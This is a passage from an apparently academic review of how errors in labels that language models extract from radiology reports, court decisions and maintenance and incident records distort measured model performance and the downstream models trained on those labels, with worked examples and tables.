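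Changes in prevalence can also look like changes in the model's performance. Suppose 30% of a hospital's chest X-rays show pneumonia in winter and 10% in summer, and the labeler's specificity stays at 95%. A perfect model's sensitivity, measured against the extracted labels, would fall from 90% to 69%, and the hospital might conclude that the model had stopped working properly.

At a prevalence of 90%, the same problem affects specificity. Of 10,000 cases, 9,000 have the finding and 1,000 don't. A labeler with perfect specificity and a sensitivity of 95% misses 450 real cases, so it labels 1,450 cases negative. The perfect model correctly flags those 450, but they count as false alarms, so its measured specificity is 1,000/1,450, or 69%. If the labeler's sensitivity is 90%, the model's measured specificity is 53%.

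Chavoshi and colleagues recommend prompts that favor specificity for rare findings and sensitivity for common ones. At 10% prevalence, losing one percentage point of specificity adds 90 wrong labels per 10,000 records, compared with 10 for losing one point of sensitivity.

This advice could do harm if the same labels also train the model. A prompt that stops counting "possible pneumonia" as positive would probably produce fewer false positives, but a model trained on those labels could learn to miss faint pneumonias.

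### Why most random trials fall below the true score

For an imperfect model, measured sensitivity also depends on what the model does with the labeler's false positives. Let *v* be the positive predictive value of the labels, *s* the model's sensitivity on the real cases among the positive labels, and *q* the share of the labeler's false positives that the model also flags. Then

measured sensitivity = *v s* + (1 − *v*) *q*

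If the model and the labeler err independently, *q* is the model's ordinary false-positive rate, which is usually small, so the second term adds little.

That small term can still cause two models to be ranked in the wrong order. Suppose model A detects 92% of real cases and wrongly flags 2% of normal ones, while model B detects 90% and wrongly flags 10%. A is better on both counts, but with the 1,450 positive labels from before, it flags 920 real cases and about 9 of the labeler's false positives, for a measured sensitivity of 64%. B flags 900 real cases and about 45 of the false positives, for 65%. B scores higher because it flags more of the normal cases that the labeler wrongly marked positive.

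AUC falls too, but models still rank in the right order if the labeler's errors are random within each class. With the same labels, a perfect model's AUC would be 0.84 instead of 1, and every other model's margin above 0.5, the AUC of random guessing, would shrink by the same proportion.

Chavoshi and colleagues calculated best-case and worst-case bounds for the measured scores, then ran 5,000 random trials for each setting. The true score was often within the bounds, but most trials gave a score below it. When the labeler's specificity was under 99% and the finding was rare, the entire distribution of measured sensitivities was often below the true value.

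An example shows why the trials are so lopsided. Take a model with a sensitivity and specificity of 95%, again with 10% prevalence and 450 false positives among the labels. The model detects 950 real cases and raises 450 false alarms of its own. Its measured sensitivity depends on how far the two sets of 450 overlap:

| Overlap between the model's and the labeler's false positives | Matches with the 1,450 positive labels | Measured sensitivity |
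|---|---|---|
| None | 950 | 66% |
| What chance would produce (about 22) | about 972 | 67% |
| Complete | 1,400 | 97% |

The true sensitivity of 95% is within the range, but if the errors are independent, the measured value is very close to the bottom. It would be near the top only if the errors overlapped heavily.

A larger test set doesn't correct this bias. For the perfect model, about 95% of trials would fall between 67% and 71%, because the number of false positives varies randomly. With more cases, the results would cluster more tightly around 69%.

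### When the model repeats the labeler's mistakes

The trials assumed that the model's errors were independent of the labeler's, which is hard to defend when the model learned from the same labeler that supplies the test labels. For example, if a network learned from the released CT-RATE labels to flag small, normal lymph nodes, those answers would count as correct in a test against labels from the same source.

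Suppose a model detects all 1,000 real cases and also flags all 450 of the labeler's false positives. Its measured sensitivity and specificity are both 100% because it agrees with every label, but its true specificity is 95%, and only 69% of its positive calls are right. A perfect model would have a measured sensitivity of 69% on the same test, so a hospital using these results to choose between the two would pick the less accurate model.

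The next table covers partial overlap. In each row, the model detects every real case, and its only false alarms are ones the labeler also makes.

| Labeler's false positives that the model repeats | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity | True specificity | Positive calls that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 450 | 69% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 150 of 450 | 79% | 100% | 98.3% | 87% |
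| 300 of 450 | 90% | 100% | 96.7% | 77% |
| 450 of 450 | 100% | 100% | 95% | 69% |

As the model gets worse, its measured sensitivity rises and its measured specificity stays perfect. Independent errors lower a model's measured score below its true value, and shared errors raise it again, sometimes above the true value.

False positives among the labels inflate measured specificity more easily than measured sensitivity. By the formula above, they raise measured sensitivity above its true value only if *q* is greater than *s*, so a model that detects 90% of real cases would have to repeat more than 90% of the labeler's false positives. If the labeler misses nothing, measured specificity is too high whenever the model flags the labeler's false positives more often than it flags other normal cases, because the test leaves those false positives out of the negative group.

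Shared misses inflate sensitivity in the same way. The theory section compared two labelers that each missed 1,000 of 10,000 fractures among 100,000 X-rays, one at random and one by missing every healed fracture. Suppose each labeler also labels a new test set of the same size and makes the same kind of errors. The table shows how an ideal model trained on each labeler's output would score:

| | Random misses | Every healed fracture missed |
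|---|---|---|
| Fractures the model finds | 10,000 of 10,000 | 9,000 of 10,000 |
| True sensitivity | 100% | 90% |
| Measured sensitivity | 100% | 100% |
| Measured specificity | 98.9% | 100% |
| Positive calls that the test counts as right | 90% | 100% |

The model that can't find healed fractures scores better on every measure where the two models differ. The other model has learned to find the healed fractures its labeler missed, but all 1,000 count as false alarms in the test. Inherited errors go unnoticed in this way because the training and test labels both miss healed fractures, so a model that learned the error agrees with the test labels and there is no disagreement to investigate.

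A model's score can also be suspiciously high. If prevalence is 10%, the labeler's specificity is 95%, and the labeler and model make independent errors, a model that wrongly flags 5% of normal cases has an expected measured sensitivity of at most about 71%. If it scores 95%, either it shares many of the labeler's errors or the labels are better than the hospital believed. This check requires knowing how often the labels are wrong about the patients, which the hospital can't learn by auditing the labels against the reports alone.

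### How much overlap to expect

A simulation can't estimate how strongly errors overlap in practice, because researchers choose the overlap when they design the simulation. Chavoshi and colleagues acknowledge that their trials assumed independent errors and may not capture the dependence between a labeler and a model in a hospital. Merdjanovska and colleagues' text taggers shared many of their labeler's errors, but no one seems to have measured comparable overlap between a language model that reads reports and an image model trained on its labels.

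A model's errors can overlap with errors in the labels for reasons other than training on those labels. A faint pneumonia is hard to see for both a radiologist and an image model, so both may miss it even if the model has never learned from that radiologist's reports. When a model is monitored in use, radiologists may also see its result before they dictate. Some of its mistakes may then end up in the reports, where even an accurate labeler will extract them as reference labels.

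Using a different language model for the test labels would remove some shared misreadings, but probably not all. Farajiamiri, Sopa and Tayebi Arasteh (2026) studied 34 language models on radiology questions and warn that different models' errors may coincide in ways that average accuracy doesn't reveal. They didn't study pairs of labelers and downstream models, so their work doesn't show how much a different labeler for the test set would help.

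Unreliable human labels can cause similar problems. Hardy (2025), in *All that Glitters*, compared human and language-model ratings of classroom teaching and showed that standard metrics can hide problems when the labels are poor. Another risk is that when experts make labels by correcting a labeler's output, any mistake they overlook stays in the test.

The simulated cases were also simpler than real ones. Every finding was either present or absent, the truth was known exactly, and the error rates were fixed for each setting. Real labelers may give different answers when they read the same report twice, and may do much worse on some kinds of cases than others. Chavoshi and colleagues note that leaving out variation between runs may have made their results look more certain than they should.

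Report labels can also be much less accurate than any in the simulation when judged against the image. In the comparison by Olatunji and colleagues, the report labels included only 13 of the 121 enlarged hearts that the image readers saw, a sensitivity of 11%, compared with the simulation's minimum of 90%. A model that agreed with the image readers on every X-ray would match 13 of the 37 positive report labels, for a measured sensitivity of 35%. Part of the disagreement between the reports and the image readers comes from radiologists' different thresholds, which a simulation with a single known truth doesn't represent.

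## Case studies from law: labels taken from court decisions

Language models extract several kinds of label from court decisions. The simplest is the outcome, such as which parent a child will live with. Others include the facts of the case, each side's arguments, the role of each sentence in the text, and how the court treats an earlier ruling. Developers use these labels to train programs that predict outcomes, classifiers that find arguments in long opinions, and language models that reason about legal problems.

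Outcome labels avoid one source of error found in radiology, where a report can be wrong because the radiologist missed a fracture. When an appeal court writes that a child will live with the mother, the decision itself sets the outcome, so an expert can check the label by rereading it. The facts of a case are harder to check because the decision contains only the judge's account of them.

### Child custody in the French courts of appeal

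Zambrano (2025), in *The Judge Variable*, tested whether a program predicts custody rulings better when trained on one judge's decisions than on many judges' decisions. The data were 18,937 rulings from 10,306 French appeal cases, with a separate ruling for each child. The open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B extracted the outcome (mother, father or shared custody) and 31 features of each case, including what each parent had asked for, what the child wanted, any history of abuse and whether each parent lived near the school.

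Zambrano checked the outcomes, but not the features, against 500 hand-labeled rulings. For the appeal court's decision, which the programs had to predict, Llama had a kappa of 0.85 and third-year law students had 0.89. For the trial court's earlier decision, Llama had 0.69 and the students had 0.64. Appeal judgments often recount several conflicting earlier orders, and the students had trouble telling which one was in force. A longer prompt raised Llama's trial-court kappa to 0.86, but Zambrano used the shortest prompt for the full dataset.

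Thirteen judges had more than 300 rulings each. Zambrano trained a specialist model on each of these judges' rulings and a general model on the remaining judges' rulings, holding back a fifth of each set for testing. The best specialist reached an F1 of 92.85%, averaged over the three outcomes, and the general model reached 82.63%.

This ten-point gap overstates the specialists' advantage because the two figures come from different algorithms, ways of balancing the training data and test cases. The specialist that scored 92.85% was tested on 63 rulings by one judge and predicted 60 correctly. When Zambrano balanced the training data differently, the same algorithm predicted 57 correctly and its F1 fell to 86.54%. The general model then scored 88.59% on the same 63 rulings.

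A fairer comparison tests both models on the same judge's rulings. The average leads below are calculated from Zambrano's scores:

| Algorithm | Judges for whom the specialist did better | Specialists' average lead in F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 13 of 13 | 5.3 points |
| XGBoost | 9 of 13 | 2.9 points |
| Support vector classifier | 9 of 13 | 5.8 points |

Zambrano concludes from the specialists' lead that judges decide similar cases differently.

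### Whether writing style could explain part of the gap

Extraction errors could give the specialists an advantage even if every judge decided cases the same way. Suppose one judge describes shared custody in an unusual way, and Llama records it as custody for the mother. The error then enters both the training and test labels for that judge. The specialist learns to predict "mother" in such cases, and the test counts this as correct. The general model, having learned from more conventional wording, correctly predicts shared custody, but the test counts this as wrong.

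Llama missed 9 of the 65 shared-custody rulings in the hand-labeled set, so this effect could occur to some extent. Such errors would also strongly affect the scores, because shared custody accounts for only a tenth of the rulings but a third of the averaged F1.

Errors in the features could have a similar effect. If a judge mentions the parents' requests in the middle of a long narrative, Llama may often miss a request and record "no request." That value then means something different in this judge's data than in other judges' data. The specialist, unlike the general model, can adapt to this difference.

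Zambrano didn't check the features or report error rates by judge, so either explanation remains possible. Removing the 14 features about the parents' behavior hardly changed the scores, so errors in those features probably explain little. Removing the four features about the parents' requests and the child's wishes lowered the random-forest general model's F1 from 0.79 to 0.61, so errors there could matter. To settle the question, lawyers could label the outcomes and these four features by hand for a sample of each judge's rulings, then see whether the gap persists with the corrected data.

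Siblings may also have given the specialists an advantage. Children in the same family share many features and often the same outcome, but Zambrano doesn't mention keeping their rulings together when splitting the data. If the split was random and a child in the test set has one sibling in the data, that sibling has about an 80% chance of being in the training set. This would help a specialist on its own judge's cases, but not the general model, which learned from other judges' cases. Most of the 13 judges also sat in a single city, so a specialist may have learned the habits of the local court as well as those of the judge.

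### Korean judgments as rewards for a reasoning model

*Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) introduces LEGIT, a dataset built from 24,406 Korean civil and administrative judgments. For each judgment, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote a description of the facts and a tree of legal issues, with the parties' arguments and the court's conclusion on each. In one insurance dispute over a death, the main issue is whether the company must pay. That depends on whether the death was an accident, which depends on whether its cause was external.

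A second language model uses the tree to score another model's analysis of the case. Of the ten possible points, five are for the correct final order, two for covering the issues and three for reaching the right conclusions on them. Lee and colleagues used this score to train a small model, Gemma 3 4B, by reinforcement learning, which favors answers that earn higher scores. An error in the tree can therefore reward a bad answer or penalize a good one.

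They corrected the 300 test problems by hand but left the 24,106 training problems as Gemini had produced them. To estimate the quality of the training set, they inspected 50 problems containing 306 issues. They judged 46 of the problems answerable, three partly answerable and one unanswerable. In the unanswerable problem, most of the facts were in an attachment to the judgment. Of the 306 issues, 5.2% concerned claims with no support in the facts, and another 1% were empty or duplicated.

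This is a fairly good result, but with a sample of 50, the true share of unanswerable problems could be as high as 11%. "Answerable" is also a lenient standard, because a problem meets it if an expert could still work out the order and the relevant issues, even if some of the extracted details were wrong. Two groups of lawyers agreed closely when they used the trees to score model answers (Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.87). This agreement shows that the trees were clear, but they could still have differed from the judgments. The lawyers also worked with the corrected test problems.

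### Checking human labels and making new ones

In *LAMUS*, Wang, Pobbathi and Chen (2026) used one language model to check human labels and another to label a much larger collection. They started with 4,042 sentences from Texas criminal decisions that people had labeled as fact, issue, rule, analysis, conclusion or other. GPT-4 read each sentence with its label and flagged 1,058 labels as possibly wrong. Human reviewers confirmed 273 of these as errors, or 6.8% of all the labels.

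The paper gives a much higher estimate of 785 wrong labels (19.4%), which it says is based on the confirmed errors and additional manual checks. But 785 is also the number of flagged labels that the reviewers found to be correct (1,058 minus 273), so the higher estimate is probably a mistake. If so, about three in four of GPT-4's flags were false alarms.

Llama 3 70B then labeled 2.9 million sentences from US Supreme Court opinions. Wang and colleagues say they chose it for its performance in earlier tests, but the results they report are for the smaller 8B version. Two annotators labeled 600 of the sentences, 100 from each category. On average, the annotators agreed with the model 89.2% of the time, slightly more often than they agreed with each other (87.3%).

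The 89.2% figure comes from a sample that gave every category equal weight, so it doesn't measure accuracy across the whole collection. Rules and analysis make up 55% of the Supreme Court sentences, and these categories may be among the hardest to label. In tests on the Texas sentences, the trained classifier LegalBERT had an F1 of 0.92 for facts, 0.61 for analysis and 0.46 for rules. Llama 3 70B may have different weaknesses, but it would be useful to measure its accuracy for each category and weight the results by how common each category is.

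### Records with several acceptable labels

Lawyers need to know whether later courts have overruled, criticized or declined to follow a decision they want to cite. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *Validate Your Authority*, tested language models on 239 such citations. The labels came from a 2018 study by Paul Hellyer, who marked every label that a reasonable legal expert would accept. The benchmark excludes citations that Hellyer considered ambiguous, but 46 of the 239 (19%) still have more than one acceptable label.

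An answer counted as correct if it matched any acceptable label. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest accuracy with five broad categories (79.1%), and GPT-5-mini had the highest with the detailed labels (67.7%). Some of the answers marked wrong were defensible. One court wrote that the rule in *In re Matthews* led to "unintended and inequitable results" and refused to follow it. The reference label, "not followed", was accurate, but so was the model's answer that the court had criticized or questioned the ruling.

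Other answers were clearly wrong. A model concluded that a court had limited the ruling in *Kail v. Heckler*, when the court had corrected a claimant's overly broad reading of it. This mistake resembles the scope errors in radiology reports.

A court can both criticize a ruling and refuse to follow it, so "criticized" and "not followed" can both be correct labels, however clearly they are defined. If a pipeline stores only one label and the labeler always chooses "criticized", a downstream model can learn that preference as if it were a legal distinction. Demir and Canbaz avoid this problem in testing by accepting either answer, and developers could store all the acceptable labels for training.

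### Facts written after the decision

Judges write up the facts after deciding the case, so their account can reveal the outcome. A judge who has rejected a claim may write that the claimant "failed to establish" it. A program trained on such text may learn to recognize decisions that have already been made, which is much easier than predicting new ones.

France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, is an extreme example. According to Zambrano, it introduces the appellant's argument with "alors selon le moyen que" when it rejects an appeal and "alors que" when it overturns the lower ruling. Two papers from 2017 reported accuracies of 97.0% and 98.6% in predicting the court's decisions from their text. Zambrano suspects their programs were detecting such cues.

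This problem is easy to overlook. *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction* (2022) says the facts are the only input known before a court processes a case, but defines them as the judge's description of what happened.

Masha Medvedeva and Pauline McBride reviewed 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) summarizes their finding that only 12 (7%) actually did so. In 2021, Medvedeva and colleagues found that programs predicting decisions of the European Court of Human Rights performed worse when they learned from documents written before the judgment.

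Zambrano responds to this criticism by training only on fixed categories, which removes cues in the judge's wording. But the judge still chose which facts to include, and some of the features, such as whether a parent is fit or involved with the child, may be conclusions that the judge reached while deciding the case. Removing the features about the parents' behavior barely affected the scores, so those features probably leaked little about the outcome. The features that mattered most were the parents' requests and the child's wishes, which are usually known before the decision.

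Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, tested the criticism on 33,158 claims from UK employment tribunals. Their programs predicted whether each claim won, lost or ended in some other way, using a short description of the claim and a summary of the facts. A language model had written the summaries and had been told to leave out the outcome. In 25.6% of the 1,128 test claims, at least one of two legal experts still found language that revealed the outcome, and the programs performed better on those claims.

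The researchers then examined the 5,000 three-word phrases that their simplest programs used as input. The language model DeepSeek identified 200 of them as likely to reveal the outcome, such as "respondents failed to". A program given only these 200 phrases outperformed law PhD students who had read the full summaries. But when the researchers removed the phrases and retrained the program on the rest, its F1 hardly fell. Watson and colleagues conclude that published judgments can still be useful for prediction if researchers check them for such cues. They also argue that Medvedeva and colleagues' programs may have done worse partly because documents written before a judgment can lack relevant information.

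The unreliable list of phrases weakens the retraining result. When a law professor and a PhD candidate independently judged 30 of the phrases, they agreed on 73%. DeepSeek agreed with the candidate on 67% and with the professor on only 53%. Many revealing phrases may therefore have remained in the text, and the program could have relied on them. Claim forms and responses filed before the hearing would allow a stronger test, but researchers rarely have access to them.

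The extraction step can also make the problem worse. Lee and colleagues used Gemini to collect facts from the entire judgment, including the court's reasoning, because the facts section often leaves out important details. They found non-neutral statements in some of the resulting descriptions. The best of the 12 models they tested scored only 5.71 out of 10, so the descriptions don't usually reveal the whole answer.

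### The missing comparison

None of these studies appears to have trained the same model on extracted labels and on expert labels for the same cases, so the effect of extraction errors on legal models is essentially unmeasured. Zambrano used Llama's labels for both training and testing. Lee and colleagues didn't repeat their reinforcement learning with corrected issue trees. Wang and colleagues had both the original and corrected Texas labels, but they don't report training a classifier on each.

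Watson and colleagues came closest to measuring how label errors affect trained models. They trained on 32,030 outcome labels from a language model and tested on labels from a human expert who had read the full judgments, so repeating the language model's mistakes did not raise their programs' scores. But their experiments changed the input phrases, not the training labels. Legal models given the same text as their labeler could copy its errors, as the text taggers did. This copying should be easier to measure in law than in radiology, at least for outcomes.

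## Case studies from engineering: labels taken from maintenance and incident records

A maintenance record, like a radiology report, is one person's account of a physical condition and can be wrong or incomplete, whereas a court decision determines the outcome it records.

Most maintenance records begin as a work order, which authorizes a job and has coded fields for the affected system, the type of maintenance and the action taken. Technicians then add notes, which are often terse and misspelled. NIST (2020), the US standards institute, gives examples such as "Hyd leak at saw atachment". The coded fields can be wrong or empty. One wind turbine record lists the system as "Hydraulic Systems" and leaves the action blank, but its text describes replacing worn main brake pads. Later notes can also change the meaning of a record, because the first entry may report only an alarm, with the diagnosis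 and the replaced part recorded further down.

Engineers use labels from these records to calculate failure rates and to list the ways each part can fail, a method called failure modes and effects analysis. They can also use the labels to train predictive maintenance models, which learn to recognize from sensor readings that a part is about to fail. *Enhancing Distribution Grid Failure Data by Leveraging AI driven Text Classification* describes a similar use in Denmark, where free-text comments in fault reports could fill gaps in the data used by models that predict cable failures.

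### Labeling 16,316 wind turbine records

Malyi, Shek and colleagues (2026), in *Wind Turbine Maintenance Log Labelling Framework*, used a recent language model to label an archive covering 280 turbines at 31 onshore wind farms over 9.2 years. OpenAI's gpt-5.4-thinking worked through the 16,316 records in stages:

1. It looked for missing or doubtful system codes, which show what part of the turbine a job concerned, and proposed new ones.
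2. It read the records for each system in batches and drafted a list of possible actions and a dictionary of failure modes, with typical mechanisms, symptoms and causes. Turbines with different hardware got different dictionaries.
3. For each record, it chose one of six maintenance types, such as corrective, preventive or inspection, and an action from the list for that system.
4. It chose a failure mode from the dictionary, taking the earlier labels into account.

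The model gave its confidence in each label as high, medium or low, and it could flag the record for human review. The software accepted a label only if confidence was high and there was no flag. If it rejected a system code, it kept the old code. In the other fields, it replaced a rejected label with "not enough information". The job cost $369 and took about seven hours of processing.

Malyi then checked the final labels for 800 records against the full text and the equipment data. The sample closely matched the archive's mix of outcomes.

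| Field | Approved, all 800 records | Approved, labels the model changed or supplied | Approved, unresolved records |
|---|---|---|---|
| System code | 94.8% | 94.3% | 97.6% |
| Maintenance type | 87.3% | 64.9% | 81.2% |
| Action | 85.6% | 84.7% | 89.0% |
| Failure mode | 77.5% | 87.7% | 46.7% |

The approval rules were stricter for some labels than for others. Malyi approved a changed system code or maintenance type only if the text supported it, but approved an unchanged one unless the text clearly contradicted it. For an action label, the text had to support every action and part named, though a plan or recommendation counted as support. The label could omit other work. For failure modes, Malyi judged only the title, not the mechanisms, symptoms or causes attached to it. Malyi was the only assessor, so these figures measure agreement with one person's application of the rules, not accuracy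 against independent expert labels.

The lenient rule for unchanged labels considerably raises the average for maintenance types. Malyi approved 499 of 503 unchanged types but only 113 of 174 changed ones. If the sample is representative, about 1,240 of the 3,541 types the model changed lack support in the text. Some rejected labels confused an activity with its purpose. For example, correcting an excessive oil level is corrective work even when it is done during an annual service.

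When the model supplied a specific title for a failure mode, Malyi usually approved it, but more than half of the records it left unresolved contained enough information for a better answer. Like Doubao's overuse of "uncertain", this mistake mainly reduces the number of training examples, unless developers store unresolved records as "no failure".

Approval averaged 86.3% across the four fields, but all four were approved in only 470 of the 800 records (58.8%). A project that needs the system, action and failure mode to be right together should therefore expect many more faulty records than the average suggests.

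### Stated confidence and correctness

Every changed maintenance type had high confidence and no flag, yet Malyi rejected 35% of those in the sample. The model's confidence was therefore not a reliable sign that a label in this field was correct. Malyi didn't evaluate the discarded proposals, so the assessment doesn't show how much worse the labels would have been without the acceptance rule.

The team had compared stated confidence across models in an earlier benchmark, *A Comparative Benchmark of Large Language Models for Labelling Wind Turbine Maintenance Logs* (Malyi, Shek and colleagues, 2025). They gave 11 models just over 400 informative records to label, using 16 maintenance types and 26 issue categories. The issue categories mostly identify the component with the problem.

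OpenAI's o3 model had an F1 of 0.91 on its high-confidence labels and 0.50 on its low-confidence ones, so a developer could use its stated confidence to decide which labels to review. Microsoft's smaller Phi-4 had an F1 of 0.64 on its high-confidence labels, almost the same as its average of 0.63 for all labels, so its stated confidence was nearly useless for finding errors.

These scores measure agreement with GPT-5, whose answers were used as the reference labels instead of expert labels. GPT-5 was an unusual choice of standard because it gave the models' most common answer 80% of the time, less often than any other model except Mistral 7B. Some answers marked wrong may therefore have been right. The smaller models also read English translations, while the commercial ones read the original Portuguese.

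In the benchmark, as in the later study, maintenance types were harder to label than issue categories. The o3 model had an F1 of 0.77 for maintenance types and 0.89 for issue categories. A note usually names the component, but the labeler often has to infer why the work took place.

### How one wrong label leads to others

In the 2026 workflow, a system code affects every later step. It determines which records the model reads together when it drafts a dictionary, and which actions and failure modes it can choose from afterwards.

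Two fixed rules also set the failure mode from earlier labels, without querying the model again. If the action is unresolved, the failure mode is marked unresolved too, which accounts for 3,137 of the 3,441 unresolved failure modes. If the maintenance type is preventive or a retrofit, the failure mode is marked "not applicable", so a repair that the model mislabels as preventive is left out of the failure analysis.

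In this invented example, a turbine has a hydraulic brake and a hydraulic pitch system, which turns the blades. A technician replaces an accumulator (a pressure store) in the pitch system and writes "Low pressure alarm. Accumulator replaced." But the work order has the code for the brake hydraulics.

1. The note doesn't mention the pitch system, so the model finds no reason to question the code.
2. The model reads the record together with others about the brake and drafts a dictionary in which every accumulator belongs to the brake.
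3. The list of actions includes "replace brake accumulator" but nothing about the pitch system. The model chooses this action with high confidence.
4. The model chooses the failure mode "brake accumulator loses pressure". The note gives no cause, so the workflow takes one from the dictionary, such as wear from repeated braking.
5. An engineer counts one brake failure too many and one pitch failure too few. A predictive maintenance model learns that the sensor readings before the job came from a healthy pitch system and a failing brake.

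The finished record looks convincing because its labels agree with each other. If the model had answered "other" or "not enough information" at step 3 or 4, the record would have lacked the details of one failure, but it would not have contained a false brake failure.

Step 4 can also introduce errors when the system code is right. For records with little text, the mechanisms and candidate causes may come from the dictionary, and the model wrote the mechanisms partly from general engineering knowledge. A downstream model trained on these fields could learn what usually causes such a fault instead of what happened on these turbines. Even a title can add unsupported detail, as in one real work order whose text supported a defective generator bearing but not the "rolling-contact fatigue" in the label.

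No expert reviewed the dictionaries before the model used them, so a poorly defined category could affect many records. The most common failure mode in the team's published examples, damage to a blade's shell or coating, covers 704 records. Its description includes local delamination (separating layers), which also has its own category, so labelers could reasonably choose different labels for the same text, as with the small lymph nodes in the CT-RATE audit.

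Malyi and colleagues didn't measure how many errors spread from one step to the next. Given the approval rates for the four fields, about 55% of records would have passed on all four if errors were independent. The actual figure was 58.8%, so errors cluster slightly in the same records, but vague notes could cause this as easily as errors that spread.

The team proposes a direct test in which experts correct the early labels for a set of records and the model then repeats the later steps, once with the old dictionaries and once with new ones. Repeating the run with unchanged labels would show how much the answers vary without any corrections.

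### What label errors do to a failure rate

In *KPI Extraction from Maintenance Work Orders*, Lutz, Schäfermeier and colleagues (2023) measured how labeling affects the failure rate that wind farm operators use. They treated each corrective work order as a failure and took the inverse of the average time between failures to get a yearly rate.

In their invented example, a turbine has five work orders, four of them corrective. The gaps before the four repairs are 90, 24, 19 and 47 days. The average gap is 45 days, which gives 8.1 failures a year. The table extends the example to show what happens if a labeler mistakes a battery replacement for preventive work, or a generator refueling for a repair.

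| Labels | Orders counted as failures | Average gap | Failures per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 4 | 45 days | 8.1 |
| Battery replacement labeled preventive | 3 | 60 days | 6.1 |
| Refueling labeled corrective | 5 | 36 days | 10.1 |
| Both mistakes | 4 | 45 days | 8.1 |

In the last row, two of the five labels are wrong, but the failure rate is right because the errors cancel out. A predictive maintenance model trained on these labels would still learn from one failure that never happened and miss one that did.

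On real data, Lutz and colleagues compared three ways of labeling 3,896 work orders from 40 offshore turbines:

| Method | Failures per turbine per year | Difference from experts | Labeling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts label every work order | 8.85 | | 231 hours |
| Trained text classifier | 8.21 | −7% | 231 hours, to make the training labels |
| Assisted tagging of words | 6.89 | −22% | 28 hours |

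The classifier, a simple statistical model, was right about 85% of the time, but the failure rate calculated from its labels was only 7% too low. It missed about one in ten corrective work orders, but it also wrongly labeled other orders as corrective, which probably offset some of the misses.

For assisted tagging, a person used a program called Nestor to sort important words into problems, solutions and items. Rules then selected the work orders that mentioned a problem, excluding phrases such as "no failure detected". This method didn't use the experts' definition of corrective maintenance, so part of the 22% gap may come from the difference in definitions rather than from misread text.

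Failure rates for individual parts of a turbine are harder to get right, because the labeler must also identify the part. *Impact of using text classifiers for standardising maintenance data of wind turbines* (Walgern, Beckh and colleagues, 2024) found that classifiers performed well on specific datasets but did not transfer reliably between wind farms. Failure rates calculated from the classifiers' labels also differed from those based on manual labels. The data came from two operators and included about 15,000 reports on 342 turbines, according to Walgern's thesis, *Field-data based reliability modelling of wind turbine subsystems* (2025), which reprints the study.

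The manual labels were also uncertain. When two organizations categorized the same reports, one organization's failure rate was between 0.71 and 3.5 times the other's, depending on the subsystem. Malyi and colleagues, who cite this result, link the differences to incomplete notes, the annotators' specialties and unclear boundaries between components. For some subsystems, a failure rate based on a classifier's labels could differ from one expert group's rate by a factor of two and still be closer to it than another expert group's rate would be.

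Accurate labels can also produce a wrong count. The 2026 workflow labeled 101 work orders "replace gearbox", which seemed too many to the wind farm operator. The team reread them and found that 48 were the main record of a replacement, while 34 more may describe the same jobs. Nine covered only a planned or suggested replacement, four concerned administrative or related work, and six were unclear.

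Counting every label as a replacement would roughly double the number of replacements. An audit of individual records could easily miss this, because the approval rules allow a second account of the same job, or a plan, to support the label. To get the right count, engineers would need to link work orders that describe the same job and separate planned from completed work.

Lutz, Walgern and their colleagues used trained classifiers in their comparisons. No one seems to have published a similar test of failure rates using a large language model. There also seems to be no published work that trains a predictive maintenance model separately on extracted and expert labels for the same machines.

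### Aviation reports and the timing of the text

Aviation investigators must decide whether an event was an "incident" or a "serious incident". International rules require an investigation only for the second, but the definition is vague and agencies apply it differently. *A Practical Approach to using Supervised Machine Learning Models* (Siow, 2025) describes a classifier built to make these decisions more consistent. Siow read 475 published investigation reports and recorded 61 yes-or-no features by hand, such as whether the aircraft was landing or an engine had failed. The agencies' own classifications were the training and test labels.

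The best model agreed with the agencies 77% of the time. Always answering "incident" would have scored about 60%, the share of events that were incidents. The disagreements may be mistakes by the model or inconsistent decisions by the agencies, and the test can't show which. The features came from finished reports, while investigators would use the tool soon after an event, when they know less.

The timing of a record can matter more than the choice of model. In *The record is part of the task*, Ihshaish, Mayhew and colleagues (2026) studied 5,792 repairs of a cockpit display at GE Aerospace. Their models predicted which assembly the workshop had replaced. The labels came from parts transactions instead of text. Each repair had a customer's complaint, a technician's diagnosis and a description of the finished repair. Average F1 ranged from 0.33 to 0.91 depending on which of these a model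 was given. The difference in average F1 between the complaint and the diagnosis was 0.46, much larger than any difference between the types of model tested.

A company that wants to order parts before a display reaches the workshop has only the complaint to work from. If it tested its model on texts written later, it would greatly overestimate how well the model would work. A legal model can be overestimated in a similar way when it reads facts that a judge wrote after deciding the case.

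In NASA's collection of voluntary safety reports, an analyst assigns each report's main problem, which serves as the label, and also writes a short synopsis. If the analyst misunderstands the event, the error can appear in both, and a model that reads the synopsis would be scored as correct for repeating it. Ihshaish and colleagues found that neural networks did better with the synopsis than with the reporter's own account, although simpler models based on word counts did not. The synopsis may be a clearer description, so this result doesn't prove that the models learned the analysts' mistakes. The parts transactions at GE Aerospace avoid this problem because they don't depend on how anyone described the fault, although they can also contain errors.

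## Trials of ways to find and correct label errors

Developers can look for wrong labels with a second model, a vote among several models, or expert readers. Each method reaches only some errors.

| Remedy | Errors it can reach | Expert labels it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Relabel where another model disagrees with the dataset | Misreadings that the other model doesn't repeat | Some, to settle the disputes |
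| Take a vote among several models | Misreadings by a minority of the models | None to run it |
| Ask for several candidate labels | Wrong choices between similar categories | None to run it |
| Compare a random sample with expert labels | Errors in overall rates, not in individual labels | Several hundred or more |
| Ignore suspect labels during training | Errors that the trained model has not yet learned | A few, to choose the right version |
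| Use the teacher to estimate the student's errors | Biases that weaken the teacher's answers without erasing them | Cases with trusted answers |
| Mix report labels with an image model's labels | Findings that are visible but missing from the report | Some, to test the mixture |

Earlier sections covered the last three.

### Recomputing the labels of MedCalc-Bench

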